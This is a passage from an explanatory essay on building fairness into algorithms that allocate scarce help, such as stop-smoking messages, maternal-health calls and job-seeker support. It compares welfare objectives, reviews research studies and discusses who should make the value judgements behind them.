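
Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted three standard algorithms to the generalised Gini function. The first learns a separate Q-value for each user for every action, rather than one Q-value per action, and applies the Gini weights to these values to choose an action. The other two adjust the policy directly, giving most weight to improvements for whoever is doing worst.

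They tested these algorithms on two endangered species, four roads at a junction and 16 computers sharing a network, counting each species, road or computer as a user. Outcomes became more even and the average got worse, though they describe the loss at the junction as limited.

The weights halved with each step up the ranking, which strongly favours the worst-off when there are many users. In a programme with 166 people, the ten worst-off would have 99.9% of the total weight.

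Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-learning, also keeps a running total of what each user has received. It picks the action that gives the highest welfare when past and expected future rewards are combined. Suppose a program gives a reward to one of ten users at random, and must then give one to all but one of them. If it has recorded the first reward, it leaves out the user who got it, and all ten end up equal. Without that record, it picks the right user to leave out a tenth of the time.

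In a simulation of a taxi serving several routes, no set of fixed weights led the taxi to serve them all. Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. It learned more slowly as the number of routes grew, which could be a problem in a programme with hundreds of users.

Mandal and Gan also prove that the loss while learning to maximise Nash welfare can grow exponentially with the number of people. This is partly because they measure the loss on the product of everyone's scores. If ten people can each score up to 20, the product can reach about ten trillion, so even a small percentage error is a very large number.

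### Adding fairness later

Retraining a program whenever someone changes the weights takes a lot of computation. Siddique, Li and Cao therefore train one network that takes the weights as an input, so people can choose them after training. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the network kept the two populations more balanced than a standard method did, even with weights that weren't used in training.

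Their most flexible version sometimes chooses at random, which can raise the welfare score calculated from users' average outcomes. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off user and 0.2 on the better-off user. The first two options score 2 each and the third scores 4. Tossing a coin between the first two gives both users 5 on average, for a score of 5, although one of them still gets nothing each time.

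The inference-time alignment method leaves the original program unchanged and adjusts its choices as it runs. A second network estimates how much each action would improve welfare, given what every user has received so far, and the method makes actions with high estimates more likely. It is hard to steer the program towards helping a user it almost never helps. For example, multiplying the odds of helping a neglected user by 7.4 raises a 10% chance to 45%, but a 0.01% chance to only 0.07%.

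This may explain the results on a simulated farm, where each of four crops counted as a user:

| Program | Total reward | Reward from the least-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise the total | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same program, steered afterwards | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the Gini function from the start | 483 | 52 |

Steering barely helped the least-harvested crop. Training on the Gini function helped it more, but the total was 31% below the original program's. The shortfall from the best possible total was probably larger, because the steered program reached 804, which is more than the original did. With another algorithm, training on the Gini function still left the least-harvested crop with nothing. Steering worked better for the otters and abalone, where it produced the most even populations of any method tested.

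Kumar and Yeoh (2026), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, adjust existing Q-values without training anything new:

adjusted value = (1 − β) × Q-value + β × fairness term

The designer sets β (beta) between 0 and 1. The fairness term, which has its own adjustable strength, estimates how much giving this person the resource would improve fairness. It subtracts an amount if giving the resource to others would improve fairness more.

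In one test, four people share a single job for 100 rounds, and they lose a round's pay at each handover. If one person keeps the job, the total is 100. If they switch constantly, the split is fair but the total falls to 50. If they take a few long turns, each person earns 24 and the total is 96. Equal sharing can therefore reduce the total by 50% or by only 4%, depending on how often the job changes hands. The method found the arrangement with long turns after the researchers searched for suitable settings.

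Kumar and Yeoh also tested the method on real data about households at risk of homelessness, using predictions of how likely each household was to become homeless again under four kinds of help. They grouped the households in 38 ways, for example by race or family size. For 90% of the groupings, the method could reduce inequality between groups by 60%. That figure doesn't show whether the worst-off group did better, because inequality also falls when the other groups do worse.

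### Learning who gains while helping

Most of these methods assume that there is already a model of how people respond, or a simulator to train in. Pardeshi and colleagues' algorithm learns while the programme runs. For each person, it takes the highest average gain that is plausible given the data so far, then chooses everyone's chances of getting help to maximise welfare as if those gains were real. When the objective is total benefit, this favours people with little data, whereas the uncertainty penalty that Gao and colleagues studied steers help away from them.

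The algorithm works with the power-mean and Gini functions, among others. Its total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round. But the proof assumes that a person's average gain never changes. That assumption would be false for smokers if most of the benefit came from the first message.

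A designer doesn't need a new objective if everyone is identical at the outset. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* that, in this case, a policy that maximises the total and treats people symmetrically also maximises the generalised Gini function. Such a policy gives everyone the same expected outcome, so there is no inequality for the function's weights to penalise.

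The result is about people's prospects, not their outcomes, so identical people can still end up far apart by chance, as in the model by Wu and colleagues. It also doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, who differ from the start.

### Evening out groups

Killian and colleagues apply maximin and Nash welfare to groups of people in a restless bandit. In their diabetes example, sharing the monitors equally would waste some on patients who improve without them. The researchers therefore aim for equal outcomes, which can mean giving some groups more help than others.

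Their method first divides the help between groups, then uses the Whittle index to choose people within each group. For maximin, it uses *water-filling*, which gives one unit at a time to whichever group has the lowest average outcome. In the two-group example, the groups start at 1 and 4. The first unit raises the first group to 3, which is still below 4, so that group also gets the second unit, and the result is (5, 4).

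For Nash welfare, a greedy algorithm gives each unit to the group whose outcome would rise by the largest proportion. The first unit would triple the first group's outcome, from 1 to 3, but only double the second's, from 4 to 8, so the first group gets it. The next unit would raise the first group's outcome from 3 to 5 but would still double the second's, so the second group gets it and the final outcomes are (3, 8).

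When groups differ in size, maximising Nash welfare across them can favour people in the smaller group. Suppose one group has 10 people and another has 100, everyone starts at 1, and each unit of help adds 1 to a group's total. The first unit would raise the small group's total by 10% and the large group's by 1%, so Nash welfare gives it to the small group. If there are 90 units, the small group gets them all, and its members average 10 while everyone else stays at 1. Using group averages instead of totals doesn't help, because dividing a group's outcome by a constant never changes what Nash welfare favours.

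Killian and colleagues correct for this by duplicating people in the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. They divide the help between these equal-sized groups, then scale each group's share back to match the group's real size. The method relies on a conjecture about how a group's total grows with its size, which their experiments supported.

They compared both objectives with the ordinary Whittle index over 20 rounds.

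| Simulation | People helped per round | How much more even the groups' outcomes were | Loss of total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented population of 100 | 20 | 20 times with maximin, 10 times with corrected Nash | Almost none |
| Maternal health, 200 mothers | 60 | 2 to 4 times | At most 15% |
| Diabetes, 300 patients | 75 | 1.5 to 2.5 times with maximin | Almost none |

The mothers were in an automated telehealth programme, and the reward depended on how engaged they were. The diabetes figures are for the two versions of the reward that gave at least half the weight to blood sugar and the rest to staying engaged.

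Ratios like "20 times" can make a small change look large. They compare values of the Gini index, an inequality measure that is 0 when all groups are equal. If a policy lowered the index from 0.02 to 0.001, its results would count as 20 times more even, although the original gap was small.

The method also evens out only the averages of groups the designer defined. The six diabetes groups combined three age ranges with two sexes, so a struggling patient in a group doing well on average would get no special priority. Within each group, ranking patients by Whittle index could still leave out the same people every time.

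Maximin did worse when there was more help to give. Two of the five groups in the invented population barely responded to help. With 33 people helped per round instead of 20, maximin gave much of the extra help to those two groups, and total benefit fell noticeably. The corrected Nash method gave that help to the three groups that could benefit from it.

Killian and colleagues describe an extreme version of the same problem. As an illustration, suppose there are two units to share between two groups, whose outcomes are 100 × (b + 1) and 0.01 × (b + 1), where b is the number of units a group receives. Maximising the total gives both units to the first group, for outcomes of 300 and 0.01. Maximin gives both to the second, for outcomes of 100 and 0.03. The first group loses 200 points so that the second can gain 0.02, and the groups are still far from equal.

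Nash welfare only partly avoids this. It would split the units, for a result of (200, 0.02), because the first unit either group receives would double that group's outcome. A Gini function with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give both units to the first group.

### Matching job seekers to programmes

A planner can use these objectives without reinforcement learning. *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* (Körtner and Bach, 2026) studies a system that predicts how each job seeker would do under several options, then finds the assignment with the best average predicted outcome. The paper keeps the predictions but applies the Atkinson function to them before matching.

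Suppose a course has one place left. It would raise one person's expected time in work over the next year from 8 months to 10, and another's from 3 months to 4. Giving the place to the first person produces the higher average. With ε at 1, the place goes to the person with the larger proportional increase, which is the second (33%, against 25% for the first). The two people's combined expected time in work is then one month lower than if the first person had got the place.

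Körtner and Bach used Swiss administrative records and five policy options, and found that the change shifted gains towards job seekers with worse predicted baselines. They describe the loss in average impact as moderate. They had to estimate how the job seekers would have fared under the new assignments.

Körtner and Bach also suggest reporting a policy's average impact separately for people at different baseline levels. This would show whether the policy favours people who were already doing well, whichever objective it maximises.

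### Comparing the costs

Killian and colleagues' 15% loss is a share of total reward, while the 11% to 19% loss from Herlihy and colleagues' guarantees is a share of the benefit of providing help. Suppose a population would earn a total reward of 80 without help and 100 with the most efficient allocation. A fairer policy that earns 85 loses 15% of the total reward but three-quarters of the benefit. The loss from Herlihy and colleagues' guarantees could therefore be the smaller of the two.

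Körtner and Bach point out that fairness reduces total benefit less when the worse-off have more to gain. It reduces the total a lot when they can barely use the help, as with the two unresponsive groups in Killian and colleagues' simulation. The effect also depends on the period measured, since helping the worst-off can eventually raise the total under the conditions that Wu and colleagues describe.

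None of these studies used a new objective to give help to real people. In many of the simulations, the users were species, roads or crops, and the researchers set how strongly each would respond to help.

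## Which design choices are value judgements, and who should make them?

A trial can show how much a coach's message would help Alice or Bob, but not what should count as an improvement or whose improvement matters more. Designers answer those questions when they choose what to reward, how to scale the reward, which groups to compare and how large a penalty to put on giving help. Any of these choices can move help from one person to another while the algorithm still maximises a total. There is a good case for giving the final say to whoever is publicly accountable for the programme, as long as they first see who would gain and lose, and hear from users, including those who dropped out.

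### What the reward measures

A well-known example of a badly chosen measure comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that helped choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Care for Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

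Only 17.7% of the patients the software selected automatically were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if Black and White patients at the cut-off had been equally ill.

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so checking its accuracy on costs wouldn't have exposed the problem. The researchers also trained models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and costs. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this gap by 84%.

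Counting illnesses involves judgements too, such as whether mild asthma should count as much as heart failure. Neither measure shows how much a patient would gain from the extra care.

### How the designer scales it

Suppose the stop-smoking programme rewarded reductions in smoking instead of effort, and a message would help Alice cut down from 5 cigarettes a day to 3, and Bob from 20 to 16.

| What the reward counts | Alice | Bob | Who gets the message |
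|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cigarettes a day | 2 | 4 | Bob |
| Percentage reduction | 40% | 20% | Alice |
| Getting below 5 a day | Yes | No | Alice |
| Getting below 20 a day | Already below | Yes | Bob |

Medical research could show how much harm each cigarette does to a light or a heavy smoker. But someone still has to decide whether the programme should aim to reduce harm or to get people to quit altogether, and those aims can favour different people.

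The period over which the program adds up rewards also matters. Wu and colleagues showed that the policy with the higher total early on can have the lower total later.

### Which groups the designer compares

A rule that gives priority to a disadvantaged group needs a definition of disadvantage. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) describes the definition used by Armman, an Indian charity that sends health messages to women during and after pregnancy. Armman gives each mother one point for having little education, one for a low income and one for not owning a phone. Armman has found that the total correlates strongly with later health.

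Jain and colleagues class mothers with two or three points as high risk and mothers with zero or one as low risk. A mother just below the limits for education and income scores two, while a much poorer mother who finished school and owns a phone scores one. A program that moves help to the high-risk group therefore takes it from the poorer mother. A scale with more steps for income could rank her as higher risk than the other mother.

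### What price the designer puts on help

In the stop-smoking simulations, slightly increasing the penalty for sending a message changed which kinds of people got one. Who gets a message can also depend on whether the penalty is set per message or per minute of the coach's time. Suppose a message to Alice takes the coach six minutes, while one to Bob takes twelve because he has written little about himself. Each message would add 0.10 to the long-run reward before the penalty. If the penalty is 0.07 per message, both are worth sending. If it is set per minute instead, and is still 0.07 for Alice's six minutes, it is 0.14 for Bob's twelve, and the program won't send his message.

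Charging by the minute gets more total benefit out of the coach's day, but it also disadvantages people who take longer to help, who may often be the ones struggling.

Somebody chose the budget that limits the coach's hours. Liu and colleagues, in their review of prediction in social services, point out that an organisation might serve its goals better by adding resources than by working out who should get the limited supply. Designers who treat the coach's hours as fixed leave out that option.

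### Whether a user can refuse

Albers and colleagues made people's wishes one of five terms in the reward. Such a program can still message someone who would rather not be contacted, if the other four terms outweigh that wish. If people had a right to refuse, no amount of expected benefit could override their refusal.

The designer then has to decide whether to message people who haven't said if they want messages. Suppose that out of 100 users, 40 ask for messages, 10 refuse them and 50 don't answer. An opt-in rule would make 40 users eligible, and an opt-out rule would make 90 eligible. One smoker quoted in *Virtual Coaching for Smoking Cessation* (Labunskis, 2024) thought the coach should write to "someone who asks to". That rule would suit confident people, but a discouraged person might want help and never ask for it. Letting people opt out seems better for a short message that is easy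 to ignore, though a programme that keeps asking people to reconsider would soon become a nuisance.

### Austria's three groups

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, made several of these choices in a system that sorted job seekers by their predicted chances of finding work. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) describe the sorting rule in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*.

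| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Over 66% for at least 3 months of work in the next 7 months | Less |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most |
| Low | Under 25% for at least 6 months of work in the next 2 years | Less, with supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes didn't significantly improve the chances of people in the high or low groups. This is a claim about gain, but the system predicted only baselines. The AMS assumed that gain peaks in the middle group, as happened with the student-aid reminders, so it would have passed over anyone in the low group who would have responded well to training.

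The low group would have lost less than the table suggests. Its members would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. However, such training may be what some of them needed most.

Critics objected most to how the system treated women. A published version of the model subtracted 0.14 from women's scores, and caring duties lowered only women's scores. The head of the AMS answered that caring duties had barely affected men's job prospects in the data. The agency said the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Allhutter and colleagues replied that the choice of data and categories reflects values, and that the model treats unemployment as a matter of personal characteristics and leaves out its wider economic causes.

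A lower score can bring more support under this rule. If the deduction works as it would in a standard logistic regression, it multiplies the odds of finding work by about 0.87. This would lower a woman's predicted chance from 67% to 64%, moving her from the high group to the middle one, which gets more support. A similar deduction from the long-term score would lower a 26% chance to 23% and move a woman into the low group. The same deduction could help women with good prospects and harm those with poor ones.

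Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the model on data about young job seekers in Vienna. The model misclassified more than 30% of them. It also tended to put women in the high group by mistake, which would have denied them support they needed. Supporting someone who would have found work anyway wastes the agency's money, while turning away someone who needed help to find work harms that person. Choosing a cut-off means deciding how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid the other.

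Most of the statistical corrections that Achterhold and colleagues tried made the predictions fairer with little or no loss of accuracy. But even with better predictions, someone would still have to decide whether people with middling prospects should get priority.

The system never went into full use. After a pilot, the AMS planned to make it compulsory for advisers from January 2021, but Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020 because it lacked an adequate legal basis. The authority also worried that advisers would simply adopt the scores. A court sided with the AMS that December, but a higher court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment three years later.

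On 1 September 2025, the lower court again found the system lawful, as the EU agency Eurofound reports in *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court's main reason was that advisers made the final decision and could override the score. The authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. The AMS had already been forced to delete all the system's data in 2020, and its head says in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that it won't revive the project.

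The litigation was about data protection and the role of advisers, so it did not address the priority for the middle group. Job seekers would have had little say in that priority either. If they disagreed with an adviser's view of their prospects, the adviser had to record the disagreement, but the adviser's view still applied.

### Learning rewards from what experts ask for

Staff at the charity Armman found a fault in an algorithm's reward by looking at who was getting help. The charity sends each mother a weekly recorded message. Some stop listening, so staff also phone a few mothers to encourage them to continue, and the algorithm chose whom to call. Its reward was 1 for each mother who had listened to that week's message and 0 for each who hadn't, so it gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. Staff thought lower-risk mothers needed the calls less because they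 had other resources and people to rely on.

Jain and colleagues used records of 2,127 mothers in Mumbai. Armman could call 71 of them a week. In the main example, the instruction was to move calls from mothers with a risk score of 0 or 1 to those with a score of 2 or 3. Nobody could specify by hand what this meant for every mother in every week, so the researchers used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would explain a given set of decisions.

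The method first takes ten weeks of past calls and reassigns many of them to randomly chosen mothers among those who are eligible and high-risk, creating a record of what the experts might have done. It then sets rewards for listening and for not listening, separately for each mother, calculates everyone's Whittle index, and checks how likely the resulting policy would be to produce the altered record. It adjusts the rewards to make that record more likely, and repeats these steps until the rewards stop changing. Finally, it simulates the next ten weeks under the old and new rewards, so that the manager in charge of the calls can compare the results and approve the change or give a different instruction.

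In the simulation, high-risk mothers got many more calls and listened to more messages, but lower-risk mothers got fewer calls and listened less. Jain and colleagues think this may be an acceptable trade-off because, according to Armman, high-risk mothers have more to gain.

If Armman is right about that, moving the calls could increase the total benefit to health, and the old reward was at fault for counting listening rather than health. But someone could also favour high-risk mothers because they are worse off, even if they gained less. The instruction is the same for either reason, and so are the rewards the program learns from it. The reason would matter if a later trial found that calls did little for the high-risk group.

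The researchers tested other instructions too, with these results for the mothers each one favoured:

| Instruction | More calls | More listening |
|---|---|---|
| Move up to 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk mothers | 18% | 0.3% |
| Favour mothers with less education | 25% | 0.4% |
| Favour mothers who don't own their phone | 54% | 1% |
| Favour mothers whose listening depends most on getting a call | 260% | 11% |

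*The second and third rows come from a single instruction.*

The increases in listening are small partly because Armman can call only about 3% of these mothers in any week. The last instruction allocates calls by gain, and the others allocate them by disadvantage. Allocating by gain increased listening much more, even after accounting for the larger shift in calls, but listening may not benefit every mother's health equally.

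Another instruction changed what counted as success. The recorded messages repeat some content, so Armman might prefer that every mother hear at least one message in three weeks rather than that some hear all three. Under the new rewards, more mothers heard at least one of the last three messages, but fewer heard all three.

Jain and colleagues also tried setting the rewards by hand. They kept the old rewards of 1 and 0 for high-risk mothers but gave low-risk mothers 0.3 whether or not they listened, so calling them could not increase the total reward. Of the 597 high-risk mothers, 388 then had no chance of ever getting a call, compared with 7 under the learned rewards. The hand-set rewards favoured high-risk mothers as a group, but the program still maximised listening within that group, so it kept choosing the mothers who responded best.

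The learned rewards spread calls more evenly because the researchers had reassigned past calls at random. The instruction specified only which groups should lose and gain calls. The researchers describe an even spread as part of the original goal, but a manager who wanted to concentrate calls on the most responsive high-risk mothers would have needed a different reassignment method.

All these results come from simulations, and Jain and colleagues say that more work is needed before Armman can use the method.

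### What people say when asked

Labunskis analysed what participants in the stop-smoking experiment wrote when asked which principles should decide who hears from the coach. Of the answers, 63.75% favoured the people struggling most, 13.75% favoured those whose chances of success would rise most, 11.25% favoured equal treatment, and 11.25% favoured those who would appreciate a message most.

When participants in the same experiment divided 100 points among listed principles, they gave the most points to the principle of largest gain. The two methods may disagree because people often write only the first idea that comes to mind, while a list reminds them of others. What people wrote was only weakly related to how they divided their points, with correlations from 0.15 for largest gain to 0.35 for appreciation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

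The categories also leave room for interpretation. Labunskis classified helping people who lack motivation as helping those who struggle, and helping people who "really want to quit" as raising the chances of success. In a programme that measures motivation, these would be opposite instructions. But someone who wants the coach to help unmotivated people may also believe that these people would gain the most.

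Surveys on other kinds of care give different results again. Labunskis cites one by McKie and colleagues in which 51% of people put the severity of a patient's condition first, and one by Nord and colleagues in which the most common choice was equal priority, at 45%.

The information people see can also change their views on who should get priority. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public which homeless households should get a more intensive housing service. People choosing between two households fairly consistently favoured the more vulnerable one. When they also saw predictions of how each household would do with and without the service, they shifted towards the household that was predicted to benefit more.

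The first answers still have some value. Someone who knows only that a household is vulnerable may reasonably assume that it would benefit more, and change their mind on learning otherwise. But whoever writes the question has some control over the answer. People will probably be more supportive of helping Bob if a survey describes his struggles and leaves out his expected gain than if it reports both.

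People can also react to an allocation after experiencing it. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020), people played a version of Tetris in which an algorithm decided which teammate got each turn. The algorithm learned who played better, and the researchers varied the minimum share of turns it guaranteed each player. Weaker players trusted it less when a lower minimum left it freer to favour the stronger player. If Bob lost trust in the same way and left the programme, favouring Alice would also lose some total benefit. But teammates can see each other's turns, whereas smokers using an app may never know who else heard from the coach.

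### Who should decide?

Developers make many of these choices because the software can't run without them. In the stop-smoking study, the formula for converting effort into reward favoured gains by people who were already above average, and the participants didn't choose it. Developers are most likely to know what such a formula does, but that knowledge gives them no special authority to decide whose effort should count for more.

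Professionals who meet the users can notice what the data leave out, as Armman's staff did. They also disagree with one another. Jain and colleagues expect managers in different Indian states to give different instructions, so two similar mothers could get different treatment because of where they live. Some of that variation would reflect differences in local needs, but some would reflect only the managers' opinions.

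In practice, professionals can also overrule the system. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received recommendations about which employment programme would most help each job seeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. A designer who wants a new objective to change who gets help therefore needs staff to accept it.

Leaving everything to human judgement still involves value judgements. Liu and colleagues cite research on US housing vouchers that found a loose mix of values in the existing priority rules, including local ties, health needs and traditional ideas about which poor people deserve help. People at least have something definite to dispute when the objective is written down.

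Users have the strongest claim to be heard, since they live with the results. But averaging their preferences can leave a minority with little influence, even if its members are the most likely to go without help. If 80 comfortable users give all their points to the largest gain and 20 struggling users give all theirs to helping the worst-off, the averages are 80% and 20%. In the stop-smoking experiment, participants answered the questions about principles after the last session, so people who had dropped out, many of whom may well have been struggling, had no say. A programme could ask people when they join, report the answers of struggling users separately, and guarantee everyone a minimum chance of help that a majority can't remove.

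Officials or managers still have to turn those answers into a decision. They control the budget, and the public can hold them to account if it knows what they chose. At first, the AMS published neither the data behind its model nor a detailed description of the model, and Achterhold and colleagues count this lack of transparency among the main criticisms.

A menu of trade-offs could help such a decision-maker. For example, a manager could see how much each of Herlihy and colleagues' guaranteed minimums would reduce the total benefit, and choose one without understanding the algorithm. The comparison that Jain and colleagues show the manager before a change is similar. But the developer chooses which options and groups the menu includes, and the figures are only as accurate as the simulation that produces them.

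*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) argues that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision. It proposes that developers document this decision in a *Reward Report*, which would state what the system optimises, which other measures they considered, and why they thought their choice of states, actions and rewards was appropriate. The report would also state when it should be revised, based on how the system performs. Regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups could use these reports to examine a system, and people could challenge the system's design in court.

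Such a report would have made it much easier to see that the hospital software predicted costs instead of illness. It might not have helped with the stop-smoking program, because "reported effort, from 0 to 1" sounds harmless and doesn't show that confident people would get most of the messages. To reveal that, the report would also need to show who gets the help and include the breakdown of impact by baseline that Körtner and Bach suggest.
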